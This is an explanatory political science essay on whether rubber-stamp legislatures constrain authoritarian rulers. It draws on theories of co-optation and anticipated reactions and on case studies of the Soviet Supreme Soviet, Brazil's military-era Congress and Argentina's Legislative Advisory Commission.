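# Whether rubber-stamp legislatures in authoritarian regimes still constrain rulers

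## What a rubber-stamp legislature is and why its votes are hard to read

A rubber-stamp legislature approves nearly every proposal the ruler or government puts to it. Most legislatures described this way are in authoritarian states, where citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The usual examples include the parliaments of Belarus, Turkmenistan and, at the extreme, North Korea. PSA Parliaments' *Parliaments' power in authoritarian regimes* (2021) includes all three, and describes Singapore's parliament as an authoritarian legislature that does a good deal of real parliamentary work.

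The definition of a rubber-stamp legislature used here concerns only its approval rate, the share of the items put to it that it approves. It leaves open whether the legislature also changes what the ruler does. Many writers put more into the term. *Contested or established?* (Wilson and Woldense 2019) treats "rubber stamp" and "façade" as the same thing when describing how scholars used to dismiss these bodies. On that usage, a rubber-stamp legislature has no influence by definition, which leaves nothing to find out, so the narrower definition is more useful. The approval rate does not count items that nobody submits, and this omission matters a great deal.

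### How common these legislatures are

Almost every authoritarian state has a legislature. The best figures come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a University of Gothenburg project that pools the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) uses its data to show that, on average, 78% of authoritarian regimes had at least one legislative chamber between 1945 and 1989, and 92% from 1990 on. Recent exceptions include Afghanistan, Myanmar and Sudan. Their parliaments had stopped functioning, so in 2022 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world association of parliaments, lowered its count from 193 to 190 (IPU, *International Day of Parliamentarism 2022*, 2022).

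V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, according to The Wire's *Democracy declines globally, India among largest electoral autocracies*, and 74% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. That share was 50% in 2005, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

These assemblies have fairly similar roles on paper. *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes* (Williamson and Magaloni 2020) covers authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 2010 that had a working legislature, counting each year of each regime separately. In more than 80% of those regime-years, the law required a legislative vote before a bill could take effect, and in more than 90%, regimes "always" or "usually" followed the approval rules. Yet legislators had paid policy staff in just under a third of regime-years, and strong committees that shaped policy were rarer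 still. The typical authoritarian legislature must therefore approve bills before they become law, but has few people who could draft alternatives.

Wilson and Woldense checked countries since 1900 for 16 legislative powers, such as approving treaties, questioning ministers and investigating the executive. Legislatures averaged 3.7 of these powers in the third of country-years with the least democratic elections, 6.3 in the middle third and 9.9 in the most democratic third. Six of the 16 are powers granted by law. The other ten rest on experts' judgements of what a legislature regularly does, such as questioning the executive, or what it could probably do, such as investigating a ruler who broke the constitution. None of the 16 measures whether a ruler changed a decision because of the legislature.

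### What counts as constraint

An approving body constrains a ruler or government when the ruler or government acts differently than it would have without that body. This can happen without a lost vote, and the ruler need not resent it. For example, an assembly constrains a president if he lowers a new tax after deputies tell him it would ruin farmers. A government can also lose a vote without being constrained, as when deputies reject a bill and the president issues the same text by decree the next morning.

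The definition depends on comparing how a ruler governs with how the same ruler would govern the same country without an assembly. No one can observe the second case, which makes the subject hard to study.

Asking whether an assembly constrains "the regime" also groups together cases that have little in common. Wiebrecht (2022), in *The Black Box of Authoritarian Legislatures*, argues that because nearly every country has a legislature, it makes little sense to debate whether legislatures matter, and scholars should ask where, when, for what and for whom they do. For any one case, this means asking whom the legislature constrains, on what matters, and through which channel.

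The people a legislature constrains are often officials other than the ruler. Williamson and Magaloni point out that no autocrat can make every decision alone. Ministries, agencies and factions make many of them, and they want different things. An assembly might regularly constrain a finance minister but never the president. The subject of the decision also matters. Williamson and Magaloni review country studies on food safety, education, budgets and taxes, and note that such technical subjects are less sensitive for an autocrat than policing or foreign affairs. Evidence that an assembly shaped a food law is therefore weak evidence that it could constrain a decision to go to war.

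A legislature can defeat a bill in a vote, amend it (change its text between introduction and adoption), delay it, or bring about its withdrawal. Only a defeat lowers the approval rate. An amended bill that passes counts as a full success for the government, a delayed bill isn't counted until it comes to a vote, and a withdrawn bill is never counted.

### Rival accounts of why rulers keep a legislature

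Some rulers who could govern by decree keep an assembly anyway. Scholars have proposed several reasons for this, and each implies that outsiders should see something different.

The oldest account is that these legislatures are window dressing. *What good is a fake legislature?*, by Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth, describes the cynical view that an assembly lets a ruler claim progress towards democracy without giving up any power, and that the claim may even bring in foreign aid. Indonesia under Soeharto, who ruled until 1998, comes close to fitting this account. In Jensen's *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?* (2012), a set of short answers from ten specialists, Thomas Pepinsky writes that policy was made in ministries and through personal access to Soeharto, while parliament passed whatever the government proposed. Indonesians summed up a deputy's job in four words that he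 translates as "show up, sit down, shut up, get paid." If this account holds, bills should pass quickly and unchanged, and policy should look the same in years when the legislature is closed.

Co-optation means giving potential opponents seats, benefits or small policy concessions so that they support the regime. In Gandhi and Przeworski's (2006) formal model, a dictator may need people's cooperation to produce wealth and may face a threat of rebellion. The dictator can respond with policy concessions and a share of the spoils. A dictator who needs more cooperation concedes more on policy and shares fewer spoils, while one who faces a greater threat of rebellion offers more of both. The model assumes that the dictator needs a legislature and parties to negotiate policy concessions. Gandhi (2008) developed the argument in a book. In one of her cases, which Meng and colleagues repeat, the Muslim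 Brotherhood took its demands from the street into parliament after King Hussein of Jordan offered it some influence over education and religious policy. If this account is right, outsiders should hold seats, and policy should move towards what they want on the issues they care about. Only the policy change constrains the ruler, because a deputy's salary and car do not affect policy.

In the power-sharing account, a legislature helps members of the ruling elite watch the leader and one another, and hold each other to bargains. *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik 2013) starts from the secrecy of authoritarian rule. The ruler's allies cannot easily tell whether he is keeping his side of a deal or preparing to get rid of them, and suspicion alone can set off a coup. Regular meetings with known procedures make cheating easier to spot, but the allies must also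 be able to act on what they find, so Boix and Svolik argue that the arrangement works only if they can credibly threaten to rebel. We should therefore see powerful people using the assembly and the ruler following procedure on large matters, and both should decline once he no longer needs to fear his allies.

This account implies the most constraint on rulers and has drawn the most criticism. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, doubts that a legislature can restrain a dictator, because legislators answer to whoever appoints them. She thinks a ruling party that controls careers is a better guarantee. Meng and colleagues object to loose use of the term "power-sharing". If a ruler hands out spoils but can take them back without consequence, they call the arrangement a transfer rather than power-sharing. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative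 Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) describes the empirical support for this account as still limited.

Legislatures may also give rulers information. People who fear punishment do not tell the ruler what they think, so discontent can stay hidden until it breaks into revolt. Deputies with ties to a district can pass on complaints at less risk. This account predicts that deputies will make speeches and proposals about local grievances, and that policy will then shift somewhat. It is consistent with unanimous votes, because deputies pass on the information before the vote. Williamson and Magaloni report a serious doubt about this account. A government like China's can also learn from surveillance, petitions and small protests that it tolerates for this purpose, and a national assembly is probably less efficient than any of these.

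Finally, signalling means using a legislature to show the public or rivals that the regime is united and strong. The vote is meant to be lopsided, and a dissent vote (a vote against or an abstention) weakens the signal. We would therefore expect real arguments to happen elsewhere and open debate to be limited to subjects on which the leadership has little to lose. Wiebrecht thinks communist legislatures send this signal most strongly, and Paul Schuler has developed the account mainly from Vietnam's legislature.

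These accounts are not mutually exclusive. Wiebrecht thinks any legislature does several of these jobs at once, to different degrees. *Mutual Restraint in Nondemocratic Legislatures* (Hummel 2026) treats some legislatures as both constraining and stabilising a regime. Pepinsky doubts that a single logic covers them all. Every one of these accounts is consistent with an approval rate of 99%, so that figure alone can't show an outside observer which of them apply.

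### The rule of anticipated reactions

Several different situations can produce a high approval rate. The ruler may have picked deputies who agree with him. The deputies may disagree but be afraid to vote no. They may have finished bargaining over the bill before it reached the legislature. Or the ruler may have anticipated what the deputies would not accept and left it out.

Carl Friedrich gave the classic account of the last possibility in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). He describes how Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, was asked in private how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one instance, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of public opinion's influence. Crowe's colleagues discussed almost every day how Parliament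 or the public would react to possible moves, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to retreat. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions and devoted a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963) to it. In a legislature, proposers can likewise anticipate objections and avoid them by redrafting, delaying or dropping a proposal before any vote.

A made-up example shows how this affects an approval rate. Two rulers each have 100 plans, and deputies in each country would object to 30 of them. The ruler of State A takes the objections seriously. He drops 10 plans, redrafts 19 to resolve the objections, and misjudges 1, which the assembly rejects. The ruler of State B ignores the objections and submits all 100 plans. The deputies complain but reject only 1. The last column of the table shows State A with worse advisers, who foresee only half of the 30 objections.

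| | State A | State B | State A, worse advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans dropped | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Plans redrafted | 19 | 0 | 10 |
| Plans put to a vote | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Plans rejected | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 98.9% | 99.0% | 84.2% |
| Plans dropped, redrafted or rejected | 30 | 1 | 30 |

States A and B have nearly the same approval rate. But the ruler of State A changed or dropped 29 plans before the vote, while the ruler of State B changed or dropped none.

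Suppose a ruler has $N$ plans, of which he drops $d$, redrafts $r$ and misjudges $m$. The approval rate is $(N-d-m)/(N-d)$, while the share of plans that the assembly affected is $(d+r+m)/N$. The approval rate doesn't depend on $r$ and barely changes with $d$, so it depends mainly on $m$, the number of mistakes. It therefore mostly measures how well the ruler predicts the deputies rather than how far he gives way to them. The assembly in the last column is exactly as strong as the one in the first, but its 84% approval rate would make it look like a lively parliament.

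Friedrich thought this kind of influence could be detected. Under his test, if we can observe at least one reversal of an earlier decision and trace it to a person or group, that person or group probably influences many other decisions too. The test offers a sensible clue but is a poor measure of influence. State A and State B each have one rejected plan, so both pass. If State A's ruler never misjudged, all 90 plans would get through the assembly and State A would fail the test.

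His British example also depends on a penalty that many authoritarian legislatures cannot impose. Before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to make Britain's position clear because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it declared itself ready to fight beside France and Russia. A ruler who can jail or replace a troublesome deputy has much less reason to work out in advance what deputies will say. Boix and Svolik similarly insist on a credible threat of rebellion. Before crediting an assembly with silent influence, it is fair to ask how a refusal would have harmed the ruler.

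Without some such demand, anyone can claim that a ruler privately redrafted his plans out of respect for the deputies, and can claim it of North Korea's assembly as easily as of Singapore's. No count of votes could refute the claim, because we would expect unanimous votes if it were true, and the sceptic's evidence against it is that same unanimity. The sceptic's position is no better if it rests on the votes alone, since he can't use them to tell State A from State B either.

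Showing that a legislature constrains a ruler in hidden ways therefore requires evidence other than votes. Researchers could compare early drafts with the law that passed, or look for bills that stalled after deputies complained, minutes in which officials discuss what deputies will accept, or policy changes when a ruler closes the chamber. They would also have to show that the legislature caused the outcome. If a ruler shelves a tax because he fears riots, he would have done so without an assembly, so his retreat is not evidence that the deputies had any influence.

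## The Supreme Soviet: fifty years of unanimous votes

The Supreme Soviet, the national legislature of the Soviet Union, first met in January 1938 under Stalin's 1936 constitution. For more than fifty years after that, no deputy voted against a measure from the leadership, both in years when the legislature did almost nothing and in years when it was much busier.

### How it worked

On paper, the Supreme Soviet was the only body that could make national laws. It had two equal chambers. The Council of the Union represented the population as a whole, and the Council of Nationalities represented the republics and smaller national territories. By the late 1960s they had 1,517 deputies between them. Little's *Legislative Authority in the Soviet Political System* describes how deputies gathered in the Kremlin twice a year for between three days and a week, listened to speeches, passed five to ten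 important laws and went back to their ordinary jobs. Soviet officials praised this arrangement because it kept deputies from becoming professional politicians, but it also left most deputies little time to work on legislation.

Only one candidate for the Supreme Soviet stood in each district, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved every candidate beforehand. Until the mid-1950s, a citizen who even suggested voting against the candidate could face a charge of anti-Soviet crime, according to Ivan Sablin in *Parliaments in the Late Russian Empire, Revolutionary Russia, and the Soviet Union* (2024). Party leaders also set the dates, agendas and lists of speakers, and Central Committee staff wrote speeches for both leaders and ordinary deputies.

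Between sessions, a Presidium of 37 deputies issued decrees that took effect at once. The full Supreme Soviet voted on many of them at its next session. It was free to reject them but, as Little notes, had never done so. In September 1967 the Presidium issued a decree on benefits for people working in the Far North only sixteen days before a session opened, although defenders of the arrangement justified it by saying that urgent business could not wait six months. The Soviet jurist S. S. Kravchuk looked at 34 decrees of the Ukrainian republic's Presidium that later became law, and found that the Presidium had issued 12 of them within two weeks of a session.

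Several Soviet jurists argued in print during the 1960s that the Presidium's practice of legislating by decree broke the constitution. Some wanted to forbid it, and others wanted to make it legal. The 1977 constitution settled the matter in the Presidium's favour by dropping the rule that only the Supreme Soviet could legislate. Because the Presidium acted first, many of the unanimous votes concerned measures already in force. A deputy who voted no would have been asking the government to reverse a measure, which is a bigger step than objecting to a plan.

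### The voting record

In *The Supreme Soviet and Budgetary Politics in the USSR* (1982), Stephen White found very few exceptions to unanimity. Deputies disagreed three times about procedure at the first session in 1938, which he attributed to inexperience. In 1955 one elderly deputy abstained, apparently from shock, when she heard that Georgy Malenkov was resigning as prime minister.

Sablin finds only one disagreement in 1938. A Ukrainian party official named Tatarenko asked the Council of Nationalities to move its evening meetings so that deputies could see films and plays in Moscow. A colleague called this disrespectful to the chamber, and the majority voted it down. There may have been other small lapses, since the Los Angeles Times' *Glasnost Spreads to Soviet Parliament as Lawmakers Cast Unheard-Of Vote* (1988) mentions occasional abstentions in earlier votes, though it gives no dates.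 None of the known exceptions was a vote against a policy.

There is little sign of any bargaining behind these votes under Stalin. The Supreme Soviet met only twice between the German invasion of June 1941 and early 1945. In 1948 and 1949 its deputies discussed no specific legislation and merely approved the budget and the Presidium's decrees. Some deputies said openly in 1946 that Stalin had set the goals of postwar reconstruction and that their task was to carry them out. Deputies also had good reason to be afraid, since holding a seat had not protected them from arrest during the Great Terror.

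The Presidium was no more independent. In August 1938, when its members discussed releasing prisoners early as a reward for hard work on construction sites, Stalin refused because he wanted to keep the labour. Kliment Voroshilov, who took over the Presidium after Stalin's death, complained in a memorandum of May 1953 that the Supreme Soviet met only once a year, in breach of the constitution, and that neither body adopted any major laws. Even a prime minister could get into trouble for speaking too freely to the Supreme Soviet. When Malenkov's rivals removed him in 1955, one of their charges was that he had courted popularity by promising more consumer goods in a speech there.

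### The standing commissions

The argument that the Supreme Soviet later gained some influence rests mainly on its standing commissions, permanent committees of deputies that examined subjects such as agriculture, health and the budget. A party congress in 1966 called for stronger representative bodies, and the Supreme Soviet greatly expanded its commissions that year. About 18% of deputies had served on one in the previous term. The share rose to 46% in the term that began in 1966 and to 76% by the early 1980s, according to *Regional First Secretaries in the Supreme Soviet Standing Commissions* (Minagawa, 1984).

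White took this growth as the clearest sign that the Supreme Soviet was gaining authority. Sablin thinks it changed little. Presidium staff set the commissions' agendas a year ahead, senior party and government officials controlled the proceedings, and deputies got only a very general look at economic plans and budgets. He also points out that in 1968 and 1969 Central Committee staff were still proposing to create a working parliament, which they would hardly have done if the reform had already produced one.

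Who filled the seats is better evidence of power than how many seats there were. Minagawa followed the regional first secretaries, who ran the party in each region and ranked among the most important officials below the national leadership. The commissions had 46 of them in the term that began in 1958 and 149 by the mid-1970s. They also led about half of the 43 preparatory groups he examined, which did the early work on particular subjects. They stayed longer than other members. Of the first secretaries on commissions in 1970, 44% had served on the same commission in the previous term, compared with 7% of the industrial workers.

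Minagawa argues that these men could use the commissions to seek a little more money for their regions and, within limits, to influence central ministries. He confines this to matters such as housing, schools, health and everyday services. In his view, the leadership wanted the commissions mainly to help carry out decisions and calm disputes, not to improve the decisions themselves.

Little also reports that deputies did serious investigative work on land use and pensions in the 1960s. One deputy said his committee's findings on pensions had persuaded party leaders to include its proposals in the directives for the five-year plan. If true, this is stronger evidence of constraint than any growth in membership, because the leaders changed their plans. But it is one participant's account of his own success, and party leaders may already have wanted the pension changes.

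Outside the sessions, deputies spent much of their time on citizens' complaints. The writer Ilya Ehrenburg, a deputy from 1954 to 1966, considered this a deputy's main work and handled many requests for housing and jobs. Officials also compiled complaints into confidential reports. The Presidium received 2,200 proposals, statements and complaints about health care alone in 1982 and the first two months of 1983. Deputies therefore gave the leadership information, but mostly through letters and visits rather than debates.

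### What happened to the budget

Budgets offer a better test because researchers can compare the amounts before and after discussion. For each year, White compared the total spending that the finance minister proposed in his speech to the Supreme Soviet with the total in the budget law that deputies then passed. He did the same for each category of spending and each republic. The comparison is somewhat imprecise because ministers' proposals were less detailed than the final law. It also misses changes that the commissions persuaded the ministry to make before the speech.

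According to Minagawa's figures, the commissions added between 120 million and 154.5 million roubles to the draft budget each year from 1970 to 1980. This was only 0.09% of the draft in 1970 and 0.05% in 1980. White cites a finance minister's report that spending in 1976 came to 100.2% of the plan, an overshoot of roughly 450 million roubles on a budget of about 223 billion. The commissions had added 130 million to that budget, so they changed spending less than ordinary slippage did.

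Minagawa also gives the changes for nine of the fifteen republics, whose gains were usually between 0.05% and 0.2% of their own budgets.

| Republic | Added in 1970 | Added in 1980 | Growth of the republic's whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 68 million | 67 million | 96% |
| Ukraine | 22 million | 27 million | 90% |
| Estonia | 1 million | 0.6 million | 88% |

Russia's gain equaled about half of all the money added in both years. Ukraine did somewhat better over the decade, and Estonia did worse.

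Officials may have arranged these changes beforehand so that the commissions would appear to have achieved something, and the figures fit that suspicion fairly well. The draft budget almost doubled between 1970 and 1980, but the additions hardly grew. From 1972 they rose from 120 million roubles to 140.4 million without falling in any year. Real bargaining would probably have made them rise in some years and fall in others. Every draft also included a planned surplus of at least 200 million roubles, which was enough to pay for the additions without taking money from anyone. Sablin says that the amendments came from above and served the economic plan.

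However, White cites the memoirs of Arseny Zverev, a long-serving finance minister, who wrote that he and his colleagues "always expected some kind of 'surprises'" from the budget commissions. This suggests that the ministry did not decide in advance everything the commissions would do. White offers the remark only "for what it is worth", and it is weak evidence. Zverev left office in 1960, before the commissions expanded, and a Soviet political publishing house issued his book. Because he expected surprises every year, he could also have set money aside for them.

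That last possibility would count as influence, however. If Zverev kept a reserve because he knew the commissions would ask for money, their expected demands shaped his draft, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions would predict. If the party leadership told him how much to leave for them, the commissions had no such influence. The published budgets would look the same either way, so only papers from inside the ministry or the party could show which happened.

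It is also unclear whether the regional secretaries needed a legislature to get this money. Many of them sat on the party's Central Committee, and Supreme Soviet sessions brought them to Moscow, where, as Sablin notes, they could meet Central Committee officials and even the party's general secretary. Commenting on Minagawa's paper, the American political scientist Jerry Hough suggested that future research test the question by checking whether the budgets of Gorky and Omsk, two regions with long-standing seats on the budget commissions, grew faster than those of other regions. He also suggested checking whether regions with seats on the health commissions got more hospital beds.

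The commissions probably gave regional officials one more place to press ministries for small sums. The evidence that they constrained the party's leaders is much weaker. The Supreme Soviet's approval rate was 100% in both 1948 and 1978, but the body had changed greatly since Stalin's time. Its deputies discussed no specific law in 1948, while in 1978 about two-thirds of them sat on commissions, which added 135 million roubles to the budget.

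### The first votes against

Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in 1985, and in January 1987 the Central Committee endorsed his call for "democratisation". Deputies began to speak more freely that year. In June, Džemma Skulme, a Latvian artist, told the Supreme Soviet about public opposition to environmental policies. In October, deputies from Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Georgia and elsewhere criticised social and economic policy, then voted unanimously for the official proposals.

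In May 1988, the government gave way for the first time in this period. The Los Angeles Times reported that an open debate in the Supreme Soviet had forced the government to withdraw a measure on cooperatives (businesses owned by their members) and to review taxes that the cooperatives considered ruinous. This is the clearest case of constraint in the Supreme Soviet's first fifty years, but the measure never came to a vote, so the approval rate stayed at 100%, with no dissenting votes.

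Deputies cast the dissenting votes on 28 October 1988, against two decrees the Presidium had issued in July. One required official permission for demonstrations and set fines and jail terms for people who held them without it. The other gave special Interior Ministry troops wide powers to keep order, including searching homes and suppressing protests and strikes. Pavel Goryunov, a worker from the Estonian city of Tartu, spoke against both for ten minutes. He argued that the searches violated citizens' constitutional rights and that each republic should make its own law on demonstrations. Gorbachev voted for both decrees. When a few deputies raised their hands against them, other deputies turned in their seats to see who they were, and photographers hurried down the aisles.

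The figure usually quoted for that day, 31 votes against, is for the decree on troops. Only 13 deputies opposed the decree on demonstrations. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Drop Automatic Approval of New Laws* (1988) gave combined totals for the two chambers, while Sablin gives the count for each.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops decree, Council of the Union | 691 | 6 | none listed |
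| Troops decree, Council of Nationalities | 656 | 25 | 4 |
| Troops decree, newspaper total | 1,348 | 31 | 24 |
| Demonstrations decree, newspaper total | 1,368 | 13 | 4 |

The votes against the troops decree match, since 6 and 25 make 31, and the votes in favour differ by one. But Sablin lists only 4 abstentions, while the newspaper gave 24 in one article and 26 in another. Sablin lists none for the Council of the Union, so the missing twenty or so may have occurred there.

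The October votes against the two decrees did not constrain the government. Both decrees had been in force for three months and stayed in force, so the approval rate was still 100%. The deputies had changed a policy in May without voting, which vote counts alone would not show.

### Whether the rules or the votes changed first

The deputies who voted no in October 1988 had won their seats in 1984, in an election with one candidate per district and an official turnout of 99.99%. Their dissent came before the new election rules, which the Supreme Soviet adopted in December 1988 and voters first used in March 1989.

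Legislators defeated at least one government proposal, although in a republic rather than in Moscow. In late 1988, Uzbekistan's legislators rejected the budget proposed by the republic's leaders and wrote their own. Tass, the official news agency, called this unprecedented, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The legislators complained that the budget underestimated what state-owned industry could produce, which was hardly a revolt against Soviet rule.

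By then, disagreeing had become less risky. The party was asking for debate, and deputies in some republics had voters to worry about. Estonia was in the middle of a mass national movement, and Goryunov cited his voters' opinions when he spoke. The Council of Nationalities cast 25 of the 31 votes against the troops decree, which fits this explanation, though the totals do not show which republics those deputies represented.

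The old deputies' dissent was still limited. In late November, Skulme proposed that decisions affecting the republics' constitutional status or crucial interests require the consent of each republic's deputies. The two chambers rejected her amendment by 1,353 votes to 23. On 1 December they passed Gorbachev's reform of the legislature with 5 votes against and 27 abstentions.

That reform created a Congress of People's Deputies with 2,250 members, which would choose a smaller Supreme Soviet from its members to sit for six to eight months a year. Competition for seats was only partial. Officially recognised organisations filled 750 of them, including 100 reserved for the Communist Party, and 399 of the other 1,500 had only one candidate. Party members and candidate members made up 87% of the new Congress. It backed all of Gorbachev's initiatives at its first meeting, and the historian Yuri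 Afanasyev, one of its deputies, called the majority "aggressively obedient".

The new Supreme Soviet proved less obedient. According to *Supreme Soviet snub* (1989), a Reuters report in The Press, it voted by 254 to 85 in October 1989, with 36 abstentions, to abolish the reserved seats, one of which Gorbachev held. The vote visibly surprised his deputy, Anatoly Lukyanov, who was chairing the session. Deputies also voted by a wide margin to let the republics decide how to organise their own elections. This opened the way to directly elected presidents in the republics, an idea Gorbachev had criticised during the debate. The Congress still had to approve the changes, and in December it made reserved seats optional in the republics' legislatures.

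The reserved seats allow a fairly direct comparison between the two sets of deputies. They were part of the reform that only 5 of the old deputies opposed in December 1988. Less than eleven months later, under the same leader, the new deputies voted by about three to one to abolish the seats. The new election rules probably account for much of this difference, but not necessarily all, because the country was also changing quickly. According to Interior Ministry figures that Sablin cites, the average number of rallies a month rose from 194 in 1988 to 400 in 1989.

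## Brazil and Argentina under military rule: what refusal cost and when it worked

Brazil's armed forces took power in 1964 and kept the elected Congress. Argentina's took power in 1976, closed the elected Congress and had nine officers examine bills instead. Brazilian deputies lost their seats for refusing the government while the Argentine officers did not, even though only the deputies had been elected.

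### Why Brazil's generals kept Congress

In 1964, President João Goulart fled abroad and Congress voted a general into his place. A retired general insisted to the political scientist Scott Desposato that this was a constitutional crisis, not a coup. Desposato, writing on Brazil in Jensen's set of short answers, thinks the military wanted to preserve a façade of democracy. Simison (2023), in *Legislaturas y disputa por las políticas públicas en dictadura y democracia*, adds that earlier periods of military rule had made officers in both Brazil and Argentina wary of concentrating power in one man, and that they wanted to divide the responsibility for results.

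Neither purpose required a Congress that could defeat the government. Legislative elections went ahead every four years, but the military adjusted the rules to keep a friendly majority. In 1965, when the existing parties obstructed its bills, the regime abolished them and created two new ones, a large government party, ARENA, and an opposition party, the MDB. So many politicians chose ARENA that the regime had to ask some to join the opposition.

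The executive could also remove legislators. Simison counts 22 purges by 1985, in which 186 deputies and 9 senators lost their seats. Most belonged to the opposition. Presidents could also make law by decree, and issued about 118 decree-laws for every 100 of their own bills that Congress discussed. They suspended Congress three times, according to *The Ballot Under the Bayonet* (2017).

### The Moreira Alves vote

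In September 1968, a few days after security forces arrested dozens of students, the opposition deputy Márcio Moreira Alves asked in the Chamber of Deputies when the army would stop being "a nest of torturers". He also suggested that Brazilians boycott the independence day celebrations, and that women avoid relationships with soldiers until democracy returned. Military commanders considered the speech an insult and wanted to prosecute him, which they could do only if the Chamber lifted his immunity.

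The government expected to win. It had 281 deputies to the opposition's 128, and its floor leaders had allowed for about 50 defections, according to *Military Alert In Brazil* (1968), an Associated Press report in The Press. With everyone present, 50 defections would still have left it ahead by 231 to 178. But on 12 December the Chamber refused by 216 votes to 141. The majority included 122 deputies from the MDB and 94 from ARENA, a third of the government's own deputies.

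In his speech before the vote, which the Chamber's journal printed in 2000, Moreira Alves told his colleagues that the case had become bigger than him, his seat and the parties. He said chance had made him a symbol of the legislature's most essential prerogative. That argument may help explain why ARENA deputies defected, since immunity protected them too. After the vote, the deputies began singing the national anthem.

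Reports the next morning described widespread disagreement within the government and the military about how to respond. That same day, President Artur da Costa e Silva issued Institutional Act No. 5. It suspended habeas corpus and most other civil rights and allowed him to remove elected politicians, and the courts could not review it. He also closed Congress. The regime then removed and jailed opposition deputies and disloyal members of its own party. *Until the storm passes* (Pitts 2023) describes this as the military's punishment of the political class as a whole.

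The vote changed what the government did, but it would be wrong to call that a constraint. The government had asked for permission to try one deputy, and the day after it lost the vote, it gave itself the power to remove any deputy.

### What the punishment did to later votes

Congress stayed closed until October 1969, when the military reopened both chambers to elect a successor to Costa e Silva, who had fallen ill. General Emílio Médici, the only candidate, received votes from 293 of the electoral college's 369 members, and the other 76 did not vote for anyone.

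Some of this agreement came from the purges, because legislators who had lost their seats could not vote no. Those who remained had seen this happen, and Simison describes a climate of fear in Congress after the repeated attacks on it, with examples of self-censorship. In 1975, an ARENA deputy said that everyone was free to criticise the government but not to bring "subversive ideas, communism, terror and disorder" into the debate. Former staff of the Congress's radio station recalled having to be careful to stay on air.

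Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions also applies here, but with the roles reversed. After 1968, Brazil's legislators anticipated what the generals would not accept and voted accordingly. An outsider could learn this from the history of the purges but not from the vote totals. It therefore makes sense to ask when a legislature last refused something its rulers badly wanted, and what happened to those who refused.

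If fear produced some of the approval, dissent should have grown as punishment eased. Desposato reports that after the 1974 elections, the regime punished rebellious legislators less severely and they rebelled more often. But those elections also brought many more opposition deputies into the Chamber, so fear was not the only thing that had changed.

Fear did not always stop legislators from rebelling either. In *Legislative Politics in Authoritarian Brazil*, Desposato (2001) applies a formal model to Brazilian data and argues that rebellion can be rational even for a legislator who risks his career. In his contribution to Jensen's collection, he adds that legislators rebelled more over bills on sharing revenue with states and municipalities than over questions of political freedom. They seem to have taken risks most readily when their constituencies stood to gain money.

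### The closure of 1977

Ernesto Geisel, who became president in 1974, wanted a slow, controlled relaxation of military rule. The MDB won 160 seats in the Chamber that year, more than a third. Constitutional amendments needed a two-thirds majority, so the MDB could now block them. It decided to block any government amendment that did not end Institutional Act No. 5.

The amendment that brought on the crisis would have concentrated power in the Supreme Court and created a council to discipline judges. According to Koerner's *Um Supremo coadjuvante* (2018), the government held back a draft in August 1976 because judges, lawyers and some ARENA politicians objected. The version it sent to Congress in November met a few of the judges' professional demands but kept every disputed point, so the objections achieved little beyond a three-month delay.

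An ARENA senator, Accioly Filho, then consulted lawyers around the country and wrote a compromise. It would have made the courts less centralised but left alone the points the government refused to negotiate, and moderates in the MDB said their party would vote for a negotiated text. In March 1977 ARENA's majority on the committee rejected the compromise and restored the government's version. On 28 March Geisel gave Congress two days to pass it. The amendment fell short of a two-thirds majority on 30 March, and on 1 April he closed Congress. According to Congresso em Foco's *Ditaduras e governos em tempos autoritários fecharam o Congresso 18 vezes*, he accused the MDB of setting up a "dictatorship of the minority".

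Geisel then imposed the judicial reform anyway, along with a second amendment making political changes meant to control the next presidential succession. Koerner argues that the refusal was a pretext. The government had already told the MDB that governors would not be directly elected, and that it would impose this by an exceptional act if the party did not vote for it. Geisel would get his reforms whether the MDB gave way in Congress or forced him to use a decree, and a refusal would also let him blame the opposition and show army hardliners that he was in control. The rejection of a compromise that had kept the government's essential points supports this reading.

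If Koerner is right, 1977 is a weaker example of punishment for refusal than 1968, because the opposition was going to lose either way. This also helps explain why the MDB refused despite such an open threat. Voting for the reforms could have spared its members a purge, but the party would have endorsed changes it opposed.

Geisel's package also lowered the requirement for constitutional amendments from two thirds to an absolute majority, and the two-thirds rule did not return until 1982, according to Paixão and Carvalho's *Constitutional change, political struggle and the road to democracy*. The MDB could no longer block an amendment with its third of the seats. After such a change, a legislature can approve more of the government's amendments even if no member has changed his mind or become more afraid.

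### Argentina's Legislative Advisory Commission

The Argentine officers who seized power in March 1976 placed a junta of the army, navy and air force commanders above the president. They also created the Legislative Advisory Commission, which Bonvecchi and Simison (2017) describe in *Una dictadura sin centro*. Each service appointed three of the Commission's nine members, and eight subcommittees of middle-ranking officers did the detailed work. Each service held a majority on about a third of the subcommittees, and the services took turns chairing the Commission.

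Ministers, the president or the high commands could propose a bill. The Commission first decided whether the bill was significant. If it was not, the Commission sent it straight on for approval. If it was, a subcommittee had 20 to 30 days to recommend approval, amendment, rejection or return, and the full Commission then issued an opinion by majority vote. If the president disagreed with that opinion, the junta decided. The president could not make law by decree, so he could not bypass the Commission as Brazil's presidents bypassed Congress.

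Many scholars do not count the Commission as a legislature because nobody elected it. Simison counts it as one because no law could pass without it under the regime's own rules. In practice, however, some important decisions did not go through the Commission. The junta imposed its main repressive laws before the Commission existed, and the junta and the high commands made the decision to go to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The economic team also hurried its first measures through in the regime's first month, before the Commission could start work.

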